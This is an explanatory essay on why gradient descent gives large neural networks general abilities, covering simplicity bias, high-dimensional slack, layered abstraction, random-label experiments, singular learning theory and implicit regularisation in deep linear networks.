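# Why gradient descent produces general abilities in large neural networks: simplicity bias, high-dimensional slack and layered abstraction

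## The question and the three proposed explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent sets them by repeatedly changing each one slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a collection of examples. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters, and after training they can translate, write software and prove theorems, although no programmer gave them rules for these tasks. Researchers do not yet know why such a simple procedure produces such general abilities. They have proposed three main explanations, which partly compete and partly fit together: that training favours simple functions, that an enormous number of parameters makes good settings easy to reach, and that networks with many layers build abstract concepts out of simpler ones.

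### One step of training

The standard network is a chain of layers. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, write it as

$$f(x;\theta)=\sigma_L(W_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(W_1x)\cdots)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The first layer multiplies $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$ and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma_1$, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on through all $L$ layers. The number of layers is the network's depth, the number of units in a layer is its width, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Without the nonlinear functions, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication.

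The loss is the average error over the training examples. Each step of gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter (the gradient, $\nabla$) and moves the parameters the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla\,\text{loss}(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

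To illustrate one step of gradient descent, suppose a model predicts the price of a café order as $w_1$ times the number of coffees plus $w_2$ times the number of rolls. The only training example is an order of one coffee and one roll that cost 4 euros. Both weights start at 0, so the model predicts 0 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is $2\times(0-4)\times1=-8$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each weight rises by 0.8. The prediction is now 1.6 and the loss 5.76. Further steps move both weights towards 2 and the loss towards zero.

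Weights of 4 and 0 would also match the bill, as would −10 and 14, but these settings give very different prices for a coffee on its own. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. It can interpolate (fit the training data perfectly) in infinitely many ways, and its generalisation (its accuracy on data outside the training set) depends on which of them training arrives at. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at one solution rather than another. Here the bias comes from the optimiser. Both weights start equal and change by the same amount at every step, so they both end at 2 euros, whether or not the café charges that for a coffee. This is a simple example of implicit regularisation, a preference that nobody wrote into the loss.

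Researchers often picture the loss as a height above the space of all parameter settings, and call the resulting surface the loss landscape. In the café bill example, the lowest points form the line $w_1+w_2=4$, and moving along it doesn't change the loss. A network with millions of parameters can have a great many such directions, which are called high-dimensional slack.

### Abilities that no loss function names

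Developers first pretrain a large language model using a loss that measures only how well it predicts the next fragment of text, then adapt it to tasks in post-training. The resulting models now carry out long programming jobs and contribute to research mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

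### The random-label experiment

The modern form of the puzzle goes back to an experiment on image classification. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. They trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on 50,000 of the photographs. It learned to classify all of them correctly, along with 85.75% of the unseen test photographs. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that no rule connected picture and label, and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

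Zhang and colleagues found that networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones, although they had expected an impossible task to make training slow or fail. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels without retuning. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When the researchers corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted every training label, and its test accuracy declined steadily as the corrupted share grew. It evidently learned whatever pattern was left and memorised the rest.

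These results exposed a limit of an older theory that had worked well for simpler methods, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains for philosophers. The theory is based on the capacity of the whole class of functions that a learner could return, which is roughly the flexibility of that class in fitting arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small relative to the number of examples, then with high probability every function in the class has similar error on the training data and on new data. A network that can fit 50,000 random labels has so much capacity that this guarantee no longer limits its error on new data. The network, its size and the optimiser were identical in the two runs, yet test accuracy fell from 86% to 10%, so neither capacity nor any other property that stayed fixed can explain the difference by itself.

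Parameter counts don't explain good test performance either. A plain network with 1,735,178 parameters, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, also fitted the true labels perfectly. Yet it classified only 52.39% of the test photographs correctly, about 33 points below the image network of nearly the same size. The usual precautions against overfitting did not account for the image network's success. Training on randomly cropped pictures and adding weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, raised its test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Memorising also takes relatively few parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, which comes to about 103,000 parameters for the CIFAR-10 training set.

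*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that is not a neural network. The Gaussian process also fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. Wilson concludes that generalisation never needed rethinking, because older mathematical frameworks already cover such cases by considering how likely each function is, not only how many there are. If he is right, the ability to fit noise and still predict well is not unique to neural networks. He does identify other features that distinguish them, above all that they learn their own internal representations of the data.

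### Three questions in one

"Why does deep learning work?" runs together questions that need different answers.

Why does training reach low loss at all? A network's loss landscape has many local minima, and gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it could in principle get stuck where the loss is still high. In the random-label runs, training succeeded even though the labels were meaningless, so whatever makes it succeed on these networks cannot depend on the labels making sense.

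Why low loss carries over to unseen data is a separate question. In the same runs, both networks reached a perfect training score, but only one could predict anything about unseen data.

Why general abilities appear is a separate question from the previous one, because the statistical notion of generalisation is narrower. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the standard theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A network could meet that standard on photographs of frogs and trucks and never do anything else. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hardly be just another sample from the distribution of a model's training text. An explanation of general abilities has to show why learning to predict text yields methods and concepts that carry over to tasks the loss does not measure.

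### Three accounts

According to the simplicity account, of all the functions that fit the training data, training finds the simple ones, by some measure such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. This most directly addresses the question about unseen data. True labels follow from fairly compact regularities, which a learner with a simplicity bias will find. If the labels are random, the learner can fit them only with a long lookup table. Wilson, a prominent defender, recommends a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for the simpler ones. His example is a high-order polynomial whose higher terms carry ever larger penalties. Given points on a straight line, it returns the line, and it bends only where needed to fit the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) states the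 thesis in its title. Defenders disagree about whether the preference comes from the architecture, so that even random weights tend to give simple functions, or from the path that gradient descent takes.

High-dimensional slack is mainly a proposed explanation of why training succeeds. Gradient descent gets stuck only where the loss rises in every direction, and with millions of directions one would expect at least a few to lead down. Bartlett and colleagues treat each training example as a constraint and each parameter as an unknown, and they conjecture that training becomes tractable if and only if the unknowns sufficiently outnumber the constraints. The image network in the random-label experiment had about 33 parameters for every training photograph. Slack alone does not explain why networks perform well on unseen data, because it helps a network memorise random labels as readily as learn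 true ones. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also conjecture that training methods carry an implicit regularisation, which picks out good solutions among the many available. Some researchers argue that slack explains generalisation too, because the solutions that generalise take up most of the space of available solutions.

Of the three explanations, layered abstraction bears most on general abilities. In an image network, early layers respond to edges, later ones to wheels and windows, and still later ones to whole cars. The same edge detectors also serve for faces and buildings. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, makes this the core of a broader hypothesis that training searches for short programs built out of reusable parts. A part that has proved useful in one combination is available for others, which would help to explain why skills carry over. The two conjectures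 about slack and regularisation leave out depth. Bartlett and colleagues say that none of the results in their survey shows a benefit of depth for training or generalisation, though they think depth is probably crucial for expressing the functions needed for natural data. Layered abstraction is weakest as an account of how training finds a solution. A deep network may be able to represent a layered solution without small downhill steps being able to find it, and Furman leaves open why they do find it.

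The accounts start from different questions, so they could all be true. Furman's hypothesis combines simplicity with layering, because a program that reuses its parts is shorter than one that does not. Wilson connects slack to simplicity by listing overparameterisation among the ways to give a learner a soft preference for simple functions. Disputes arise where two accounts offer competing explanations for the same thing. For example, if good solutions fill most of the available space, gradient descent needs no special preference for them, and almost any method that fits the data would work.

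### The data as a fourth source

Part of the explanation may lie in the data rather than the network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so deep learning must exploit something that its successful applications share. They list candidates: images and sounds have similar power-law spectra, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and both pictures and texts have a hierarchical structure of parts within parts. A layered network would be good at capturing this hierarchical structure, so the layering explanation depends on the data more than it may seem to. The random-label experiment also suggests that the data matter, since only the labels changed.

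It is hard to tell from trained networks how much the data contribute to their general abilities. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small shared filters, and transformers, the design behind language models, perform about equally well on images when researchers match their computing power, data and training recipes. They read this as a sign that different architectures share an inductive bias. But the results would look much the same if the structure of the data accounted for most of the performance and the architecture mattered little.

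### Where theory stands

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, a mathematical theory that predicts the course and results of training as physics predicts motion. They are optimistic because every weight, gradient and loss value in a network can be measured, so the obstacle, in their view, is complexity rather than hidden information. They grant that present understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in how engineers build networks day to day.

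They accept both simplicity bias and high dimensionality as answers that "capture important principles", but these answers don't explain the mechanism, and the gaps they name concern all three explanations. Researchers have precisely described the bias towards simple functions only in very specific settings, and nobody knows whether the right measure of simplicity is program length, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else. Theorists can solve networks without nonlinear functions and networks whose internal representations hardly change during training, but they have no general solvable model that is both deep and nonlinear and would show what depth contributes. They also have no theory of natural data. Even the best-known regularity in the field, that test loss falls along a smooth power law as models, data and computing power grow, has no agreed derivation, and no theory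 can reliably predict how steep the fall will be.

Simon and colleagues expect progress on these problems within a decade. But their programme aims at coarse quantities averaged over many weights and examples. They place the study of a model's capabilities at the level of its "psychology", which is the level farthest from their mechanics. The emerging theory is therefore least equipped to explain general abilities.

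## Why randomly chosen weights tend to give simple functions

Researchers can find out how much of the preference for simple functions comes from a network's architecture by studying untrained networks. They give a network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. If simple functions turn up much more often than expected by chance, the preference exists before gradient descent begins.

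### Many weight settings, one function

A network's parameters determine which function it computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this mapping from parameters to functions the parameter-function map.

Many settings of the weights give the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. If a unit uses ReLU, the nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. These symmetries exist whatever function the network computes, but the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* explains that others depend on the function. For example, when a unit's outgoing weights are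 zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A function that needs only a few working units leaves many weights free in this way, so one would expect it to fill more of the parameter space than a function that needs every unit finely tuned.

The effect can be counted exactly in a very small system. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) describes a circuit in which two true-or-false inputs, $a$ and $b$, both feed two logic gates, whose outputs feed a third. Each gate can be any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, so there are $16^3=4{,}096$ ways to fill the circuit, and the circuit as a whole computes one of the same 16 functions. "Always true" and "always false" come up 680 times each, while "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" comes up 168 times, compared with 256 times each if all 16 functions were equally common. Adding another layer of two gates raises the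 share of each constant function from 17% to 25%.

Fink's gates have no weights, and his counts depend only on how many of the four input combinations give "true". The function that copies $a$ comes up 168 times, compared with 216 for "$a$ and $b$", although it is hardly more complex. The circuit is therefore biased towards functions that nearly always give the same answer, which is a narrower bias than one towards short programs.

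### What the simplicity bound proves

For real networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce the function $f$, and $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and the method used to estimate complexity, but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

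The reasoning comes from data compression. Anyone who knows the map can work out how often it produces each function and give the common ones short codewords, as Morse code gives its shortest signal to the letter E. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,024 then needs a codeword of about 10 bits. The codeword and a description of the map together specify the function, so if the map is easy to describe, a common function must have a short description. A neural network's map is easy to describe because a short program can read in the weights, do the multiplications and list the outputs.

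This bound is only an upper limit on each function's probability, so it rules out functions that are both complex and common but allows simple functions to be rare. A map that produced every function equally often would satisfy it. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the theory describes what form a bias would take but does not prove that a map is biased. Evidence that networks have the bias, and of how strong it is, has to come from experiments.

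The experiments also need a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues write each function as the string of its outputs and count how many distinct "words" Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, needs to build that string. The count depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, even though that order is not part of the function. The digits of π would also get a high count, although a short program can print them. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest equivalent Boolean expression, gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on this one measure.

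### Sampling from 10³⁸ functions

The main experiment used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output. The inputs have $2^7=128$ possible combinations. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

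Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random parameter settings. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all of the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The frequencies fitted Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With this many functions, the most common one would have a probability of about 1 in 89 under this law, more than $10^{36}$ times its probability in a uniform draw. They estimated from the fit that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but only about the first ten can be checked with a sample of ten billion, so the rest is extrapolation.

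They also estimated how likely random weights are to reproduce every label in a set of training images. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. This helps explain the random-label experiment. A network can represent a lookup table for 50,000 random labels, but only a tiny share of its weight settings do so.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

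Although random networks have a strong bias toward simple functions, some other property could be the reason trained networks predict well. Finding out requires changing only the bias, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues did in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025).

They kept the seven-input problem but used a network with ten layers of 40 units and replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. They drew the random weights from a bell curve and varied its width, $\sigma_w$. When the weights are small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. When the weights are large, the network is chaotic, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The bias towards simple functions is strong at $\sigma_w=1$ and much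 weaker at $\sigma_w=8$. A ReLU network would not have worked for this experiment because its bias barely changes with $\sigma_w$.

The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong, since plain SGD often fails to fit such functions. When the target function was simple, the chaotic network predicted the unseen half much worse than the ordered one. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the ordered network learned simpler ones. When the target was very complex, both predicted poorly. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any given training set, and a control that picked among them at random did no better than guessing.

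The chaotic network did badly even though it still had a strong bias toward simple functions. The researchers estimate that it produces each of the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as the average function. This is not enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Functions of complexity 120, for example, are $2^{100}$ times as numerous as functions of complexity 20. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and random weights are equally likely to give a function of either complexity. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-0.8K}$, each function of complexity 20 is still $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, times as likely as each function of complexity 120. But random weights are $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to give one of the complex functions as one of the simple ones.

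In the ordered network, the cancellation is nearly exact, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely. This matches Zipf's law, because about $2^K$ functions are at least as simple as one of complexity $K$, so a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$ is roughly one divided by the function's rank. In his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard proves that efficient learning requires a prior of this form. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, some error on unseen data is unavoidable, and if they fall faster, the learner cannot fit many of the possible targets.

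Another test in the 2025 paper shows that the bias can keep error low, a role older theory assigned to limited capacity. The researchers discarded every solution above a set complexity ceiling. As they raised the ceiling above the complexity of the target, error grew steadily for the learner with no bias. It hardly changed for the ordered network, because that network rarely arrived at complex functions even when the ceiling allowed them.

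### Predicting what training will find

Mingard, Rees and colleagues then asked whether the behaviour of random networks predicts the outcome of training. They used Bayes' rule, which combines a prior, the probability of a function before any data, with a likelihood, the probability of the data given the function:

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

The prior $P(f)$ is the fraction of random networks that compute $f$. The likelihood is 1 if $f$ gives the right answer on every example in the training set $S$, and 0 otherwise. $P(S)$ is the probability that random weights fit the whole training set, which is the same for every $f$. So in this picture, learning eliminates every function that disagrees with the data and keeps the relative odds of the rest.

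Averaged over many training sets of $m$ examples, the likelihood of a function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs is about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting all 64 examples in a training set of that size. There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so the researchers grouped them by complexity. They multiplied the prior for each complexity level by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions they had found at that level.

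They compared the prediction with 1,000 training runs for each of several targets and training-set sizes. The prediction captured the main features of the results for both the ordered and the chaotic network, including the shift towards the target's complexity as the training set grew. They had measured the prior without any data and the likelihood without any network, so the two separate the architecture's contribution from the data's. How closely SGD follows random sampling in larger networks is a separate question.

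The evidence for images is less direct, because these systems are too big for the researchers to calculate the likelihood. They could show a similar pattern but could not repeat the prediction. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger initial weights and more layers, both of which make a network more chaotic, also made its predictions worse. On the digits, larger weights again shifted random networks towards more complex functions, measured here by how densely the boundaries between classes are packed.

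### What the reviewers objected to

The published *Peer Review File* shows that the reviewers disagreed sharply. One recommended rejection twice, mainly because nobody uses a ten-layer network on seven Boolean inputs, and proposed a title that would limit the claim to that case. The authors replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet. They argued that their small network contains the puzzle that needs explaining because it can easily overfit. They also added a test with 128 inputs, in which an ordinary network still generalised on simple functions, networks with slightly larger weights did not generalise at all, and none generalised on complex functions. The added test answers the objection about size better than the one about realism, since a longer list of zeros and ones is still very different from photographs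 or text.

Another reviewer objected that infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, and that theorists already understand fairly well when kernel methods generalise. These are older techniques that compare a new case with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The authors answered that theorists can use kernel theory to calculate the error on a given task, but that it does not explain why the similarity measures built into networks suit real tasks. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication.

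The exchange does show that the bias cannot explain what feature learning adds, because infinitely wide networks reproduce the Boolean findings even though their internal representations stay fixed during training. The authors agree, and suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

### How the choice of components sets the bias

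The difference between tanh and ReLU suggests that the preference for simple functions depends on a network's design. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift* by comparing untrained networks of many designs. They fed each network a regular grid of points and treated the outputs as an image. They measured the image's complexity in three ways: how rapidly it fluctuates, what order of polynomial is needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

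With ReLU activations, almost every random network computed a simple function, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply with more layers or larger weights. Width made no difference. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, are both standard in modern networks. Residual connections kept complexity low for every activation function, and layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers in language models do, raised complexity.

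Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless for prediction. In another experiment, networks classified lists of whole numbers by the remainder of their sum. The three versions of the task differed in how rapidly the correct answer alternated between two classes. A ReLU network generalised only on the slowest version, though it could fit the training data for the other two perfectly. Some networks with other activations solved all three after the researchers tuned the scale of the signals to favour more complex functions. A strong bias towards simple functions therefore hurts generalisation when the target is complex, and the bias in the untrained network carries over to the trained one.

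The results also hold, at least roughly, for the architecture behind language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each copy with its own random weights. The sequences were fairly simple on average. Replacing the activation function with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the small networks. The fact that untrained models tend to produce repetitive text explains little of what trained models can do.

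Adding layers favours simple functions only in some architectures. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer. More layers also give simpler functions in Fink's circuits, but more complex ones in tanh networks. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and normalisation became popular partly because engineers kept whatever worked on real data, which tend to have simple patterns. If so, decades of trial and error by engineers partly explain the bias.

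### Simplicity as the shortest logical formula

Claiming a bias towards simple functions also requires a definition of "simple", and Lempel–Ziv is a stand-in chosen for convenience. In his thesis, Mingard derives a measure from the architecture itself for discrete fully connected networks. He proves that these networks correspond one to one with logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of "and" clauses joined by "or", such as "($a$ and $b$) or (not $a$ and $c$)". The complexity of a function is then the length of the shortest such formula for it, which corresponds to the smallest total size of weights that can produce the function.

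Mingard shows that random weights in these networks exponentially favour functions with short formulas. Only functions with short formulas are learnable. Weight decay, a common training technique, strengthens this preference because penalising large weights in these networks amounts to penalising long formulas. It should therefore improve prediction.

The measure can rank functions differently from Kolmogorov complexity. Parity, which indicates whether the number of ones in the input is odd, takes one line of computer code, but in disjunctive normal form, parity of seven inputs needs 64 clauses, each containing all seven inputs. Mingard treats parity as a special case that these networks generalise badly on. By program length it would be among the easiest functions to learn, so what counts as simple for a network depends on what its architecture can express briefly.

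### Measuring the space around a solution

Most networks produce continuous outputs, and researchers can no longer count functions one by one. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, looks instead at how much parameter space surrounds a solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to measure individual trained networks. They take a minimum of the loss and consider the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above it. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks too, usually in proportion to a power of $\epsilon$:

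$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means many good weight settings remain even under a strict tolerance, so specifying the solution takes few bits of precision.

Two losses, each with two parameters, show the difference. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the area 100 times smaller. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minima form two crossing lines. The low-loss area near the crossing point is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the area only about 3 times smaller. The second model therefore behaves as if it had far fewer parameters. The café bill is an intermediate case with $\lambda=1/2$,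 because its solutions form a single line and the data constrain only one direction.

In an ordinary statistical model, where every parameter matters, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much smaller, and it enters a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After $n$ training examples, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n,$$

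where $L$ is the average loss at the solution. A Bayesian learner, which starts from random weights and reweights them by how well they fit the data, puts more probability on regions with lower free energy. If two solutions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, then with 50,000 examples it favours the one with the smaller coefficient by a factor of roughly 50,000.

When two solutions fit the data differently, the amount of data determines which has the lower free energy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon, with $\lambda=7$ and a loss of 0.069. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with $\lambda=8.5$ and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon constrains three more parameters, which accounts for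 the difference of 3/2 in $\lambda$. With few examples, the penalty $\lambda\log n$ matters more, so the pentagon has the lower free energy. As $n$ grows, the loss term $nL$ outgrows the penalty, and the hexagon eventually has the lower free energy.

This makes precise the idea that solutions with more room around them are easier to find at random. But $\lambda$ counts effective parameters, and nobody has shown that a low count always means a short program. $\lambda$ also describes the volume only in the limit of very small tolerances. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a way to estimate the volume itself, including for networks far from a minimum. The free-energy formula applies to Bayesian learners. The essay on symmetries strongly supports the theory, but names the theory's unclear relation to SGD as the biggest source of doubt.

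Lau and colleagues tested their method of estimating $\lambda$ on networks without nonlinear functions, for which the exact value is known, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step into the next) each led to a lower estimated $\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, even though most of the runs reached zero training loss. The true values for this network are unknown, so only comparisons between runs are meaningful. All the runs used the same architecture and therefore the same parameter-function map, so the differences in $\lambda$ must come from how gradient descent moved through the parameter space.

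## How gradient descent itself favours simple solutions

Random weights are already biased towards simple solutions, and gradient descent adds a further bias. This is clearest in linear regression, where a few lines of algebra show which of the many possible solutions training finds.

### The smallest weights that fit the data

Suppose a café order of two coffees and one roll costs 10 euros. A model predicts the price as $2w_1+w_2$, and both weights start at zero. The loss is $(2w_1+w_2-10)^2$, and its gradient is

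$$2\,(2w_1+w_2-10)\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The number in front of $(2,1)$ shrinks during training, but $(2,1)$ stays the same because it is the input. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form $(2c,c)$. With a learning rate of 0.05, they move to $(2,1)$, then $(3,1.5)$, then $(3.5,1.75)$, halving the error each time. They approach $(4,2)$, the only point of this form that matches the bill.

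Every other solution has the form $(4+t,\,2-2t)$ for some number $t$. Its squared length is $(4+t)^2+(2-2t)^2=20+5t^2$, which is smallest when $t=0$. So gradient descent has found the solution with the smallest length, or norm, even though the loss has no term for length. The same argument works for any number of examples, because each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so the total change to the weights is too.

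This result depends on the starting point and the units. From $(0,5)$, training ends at $(2,6)$, the nearest solution. If the café counts rolls in halves, the same order has two coffees and two half-rolls, and each gets a price of 2.50 euros, so a whole roll costs 5 euros instead of 2. Gradient descent favours small weights, but what small weights mean for the prices depends on how the model turns weights into predictions, which changes when layers are added.

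### Strong patterns before weak ones

A deep linear network has no nonlinear functions, so its layers together compute no more than a single matrix could, but its depth changes how it learns.

Any matrix is a sum of separate modes, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output. The strength of a mode is called its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of modes with non-zero strength.

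Take a single mode with target strength $s^*$, and suppose each of $L$ layers contributes the same factor $a$, so that the current strength is $s=a^L$. With a loss of $\tfrac12(s^*-s)^2$ and very small steps, a limit that theorists call gradient flow, each factor grows at the rate $(s^*-s)\,a^{L-1}$. The strength changes $L\,a^{L-1}$ times as fast as each factor, which gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=L\,s^{\,2-2/L}\,(s^*-s).$$

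With one layer the exponent is zero, so a mode's growth rate depends only on the remaining error. With two or more layers, the rate also depends on the mode's current strength, so a mode near zero grows very slowly.

Suppose a strong mode has a target of 4, a weak mode has a target of 1, and both start at 0.001. With one layer, they reach 90% of their targets at the same time. With two layers, the weak mode is at 1.4% of its target when the strong one reaches 90%, and with three layers it is at 0.24%. This large gap requires small initial weights. If both modes of the two-layer network start at 0.5, the weak one is at 74% when the strong one reaches 90%.

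*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proved the general version for many modes and a wide range of losses. The proof assumes gradient flow and a "balanced" start, in which the weight matrices of neighbouring layers match in a precise sense, as small random weights approximately do. The simple formula above also assumes that the modes do not interfere with each other. According to Simon and colleagues, other work has found that noisier batches and weight decay also strengthen the tendency to learn one part of a task before another.

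If the data specify the whole matrix, networks of every depth reach the same answer, and the order of learning matters only if training stops early. If the data specify only part of the matrix, the order can change the final answer.

### Low rank without a small norm

In matrix completion, a learner sees some entries of a table, such as the ratings some viewers gave some films, and has to fill in the rest. Arora and colleagues generated random 100-by-100 tables of rank 5, each of which 975 numbers are enough to specify. They trained linear networks of two, three and four layers on some of the entries, without restricting the rank. All the networks did well when they were given many entries, but with few entries, the three- and four-layer networks filled in the rest much more accurately than the two-layer one. On real film ratings, extra layers also left fewer modes with substantial strength.

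Theorists hoped to describe this preference as minimising a norm, as in linear regression. An earlier conjecture held that two-layer networks minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues found that when few matrix entries were observed, gradient descent instead reached solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a measure of how many modes contribute substantially.

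Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, went further with a table of four entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix}w&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The training data give the two ones and the zero, but not $w$. If $w=0$, both singular values are 1. If $w=100$, they are about 100 and 0.01, so the table is close to rank one. A huge $w$ brings the table as close to rank one as possible, but it also makes every norm huge. Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half over the random start, gradient flow in a linear network with two or more layers sends $w$ towards infinity as the loss approaches zero.

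The growth law helps to explain this. A mode stops growing or shrinking as its strength approaches zero, so no singular value can cross zero, and the determinant of the matrix keeps its initial sign. Every table that fits the data has a determinant of −1, so a network that starts with a positive determinant can never fit the data exactly. It can only get closer by making $w$ larger.

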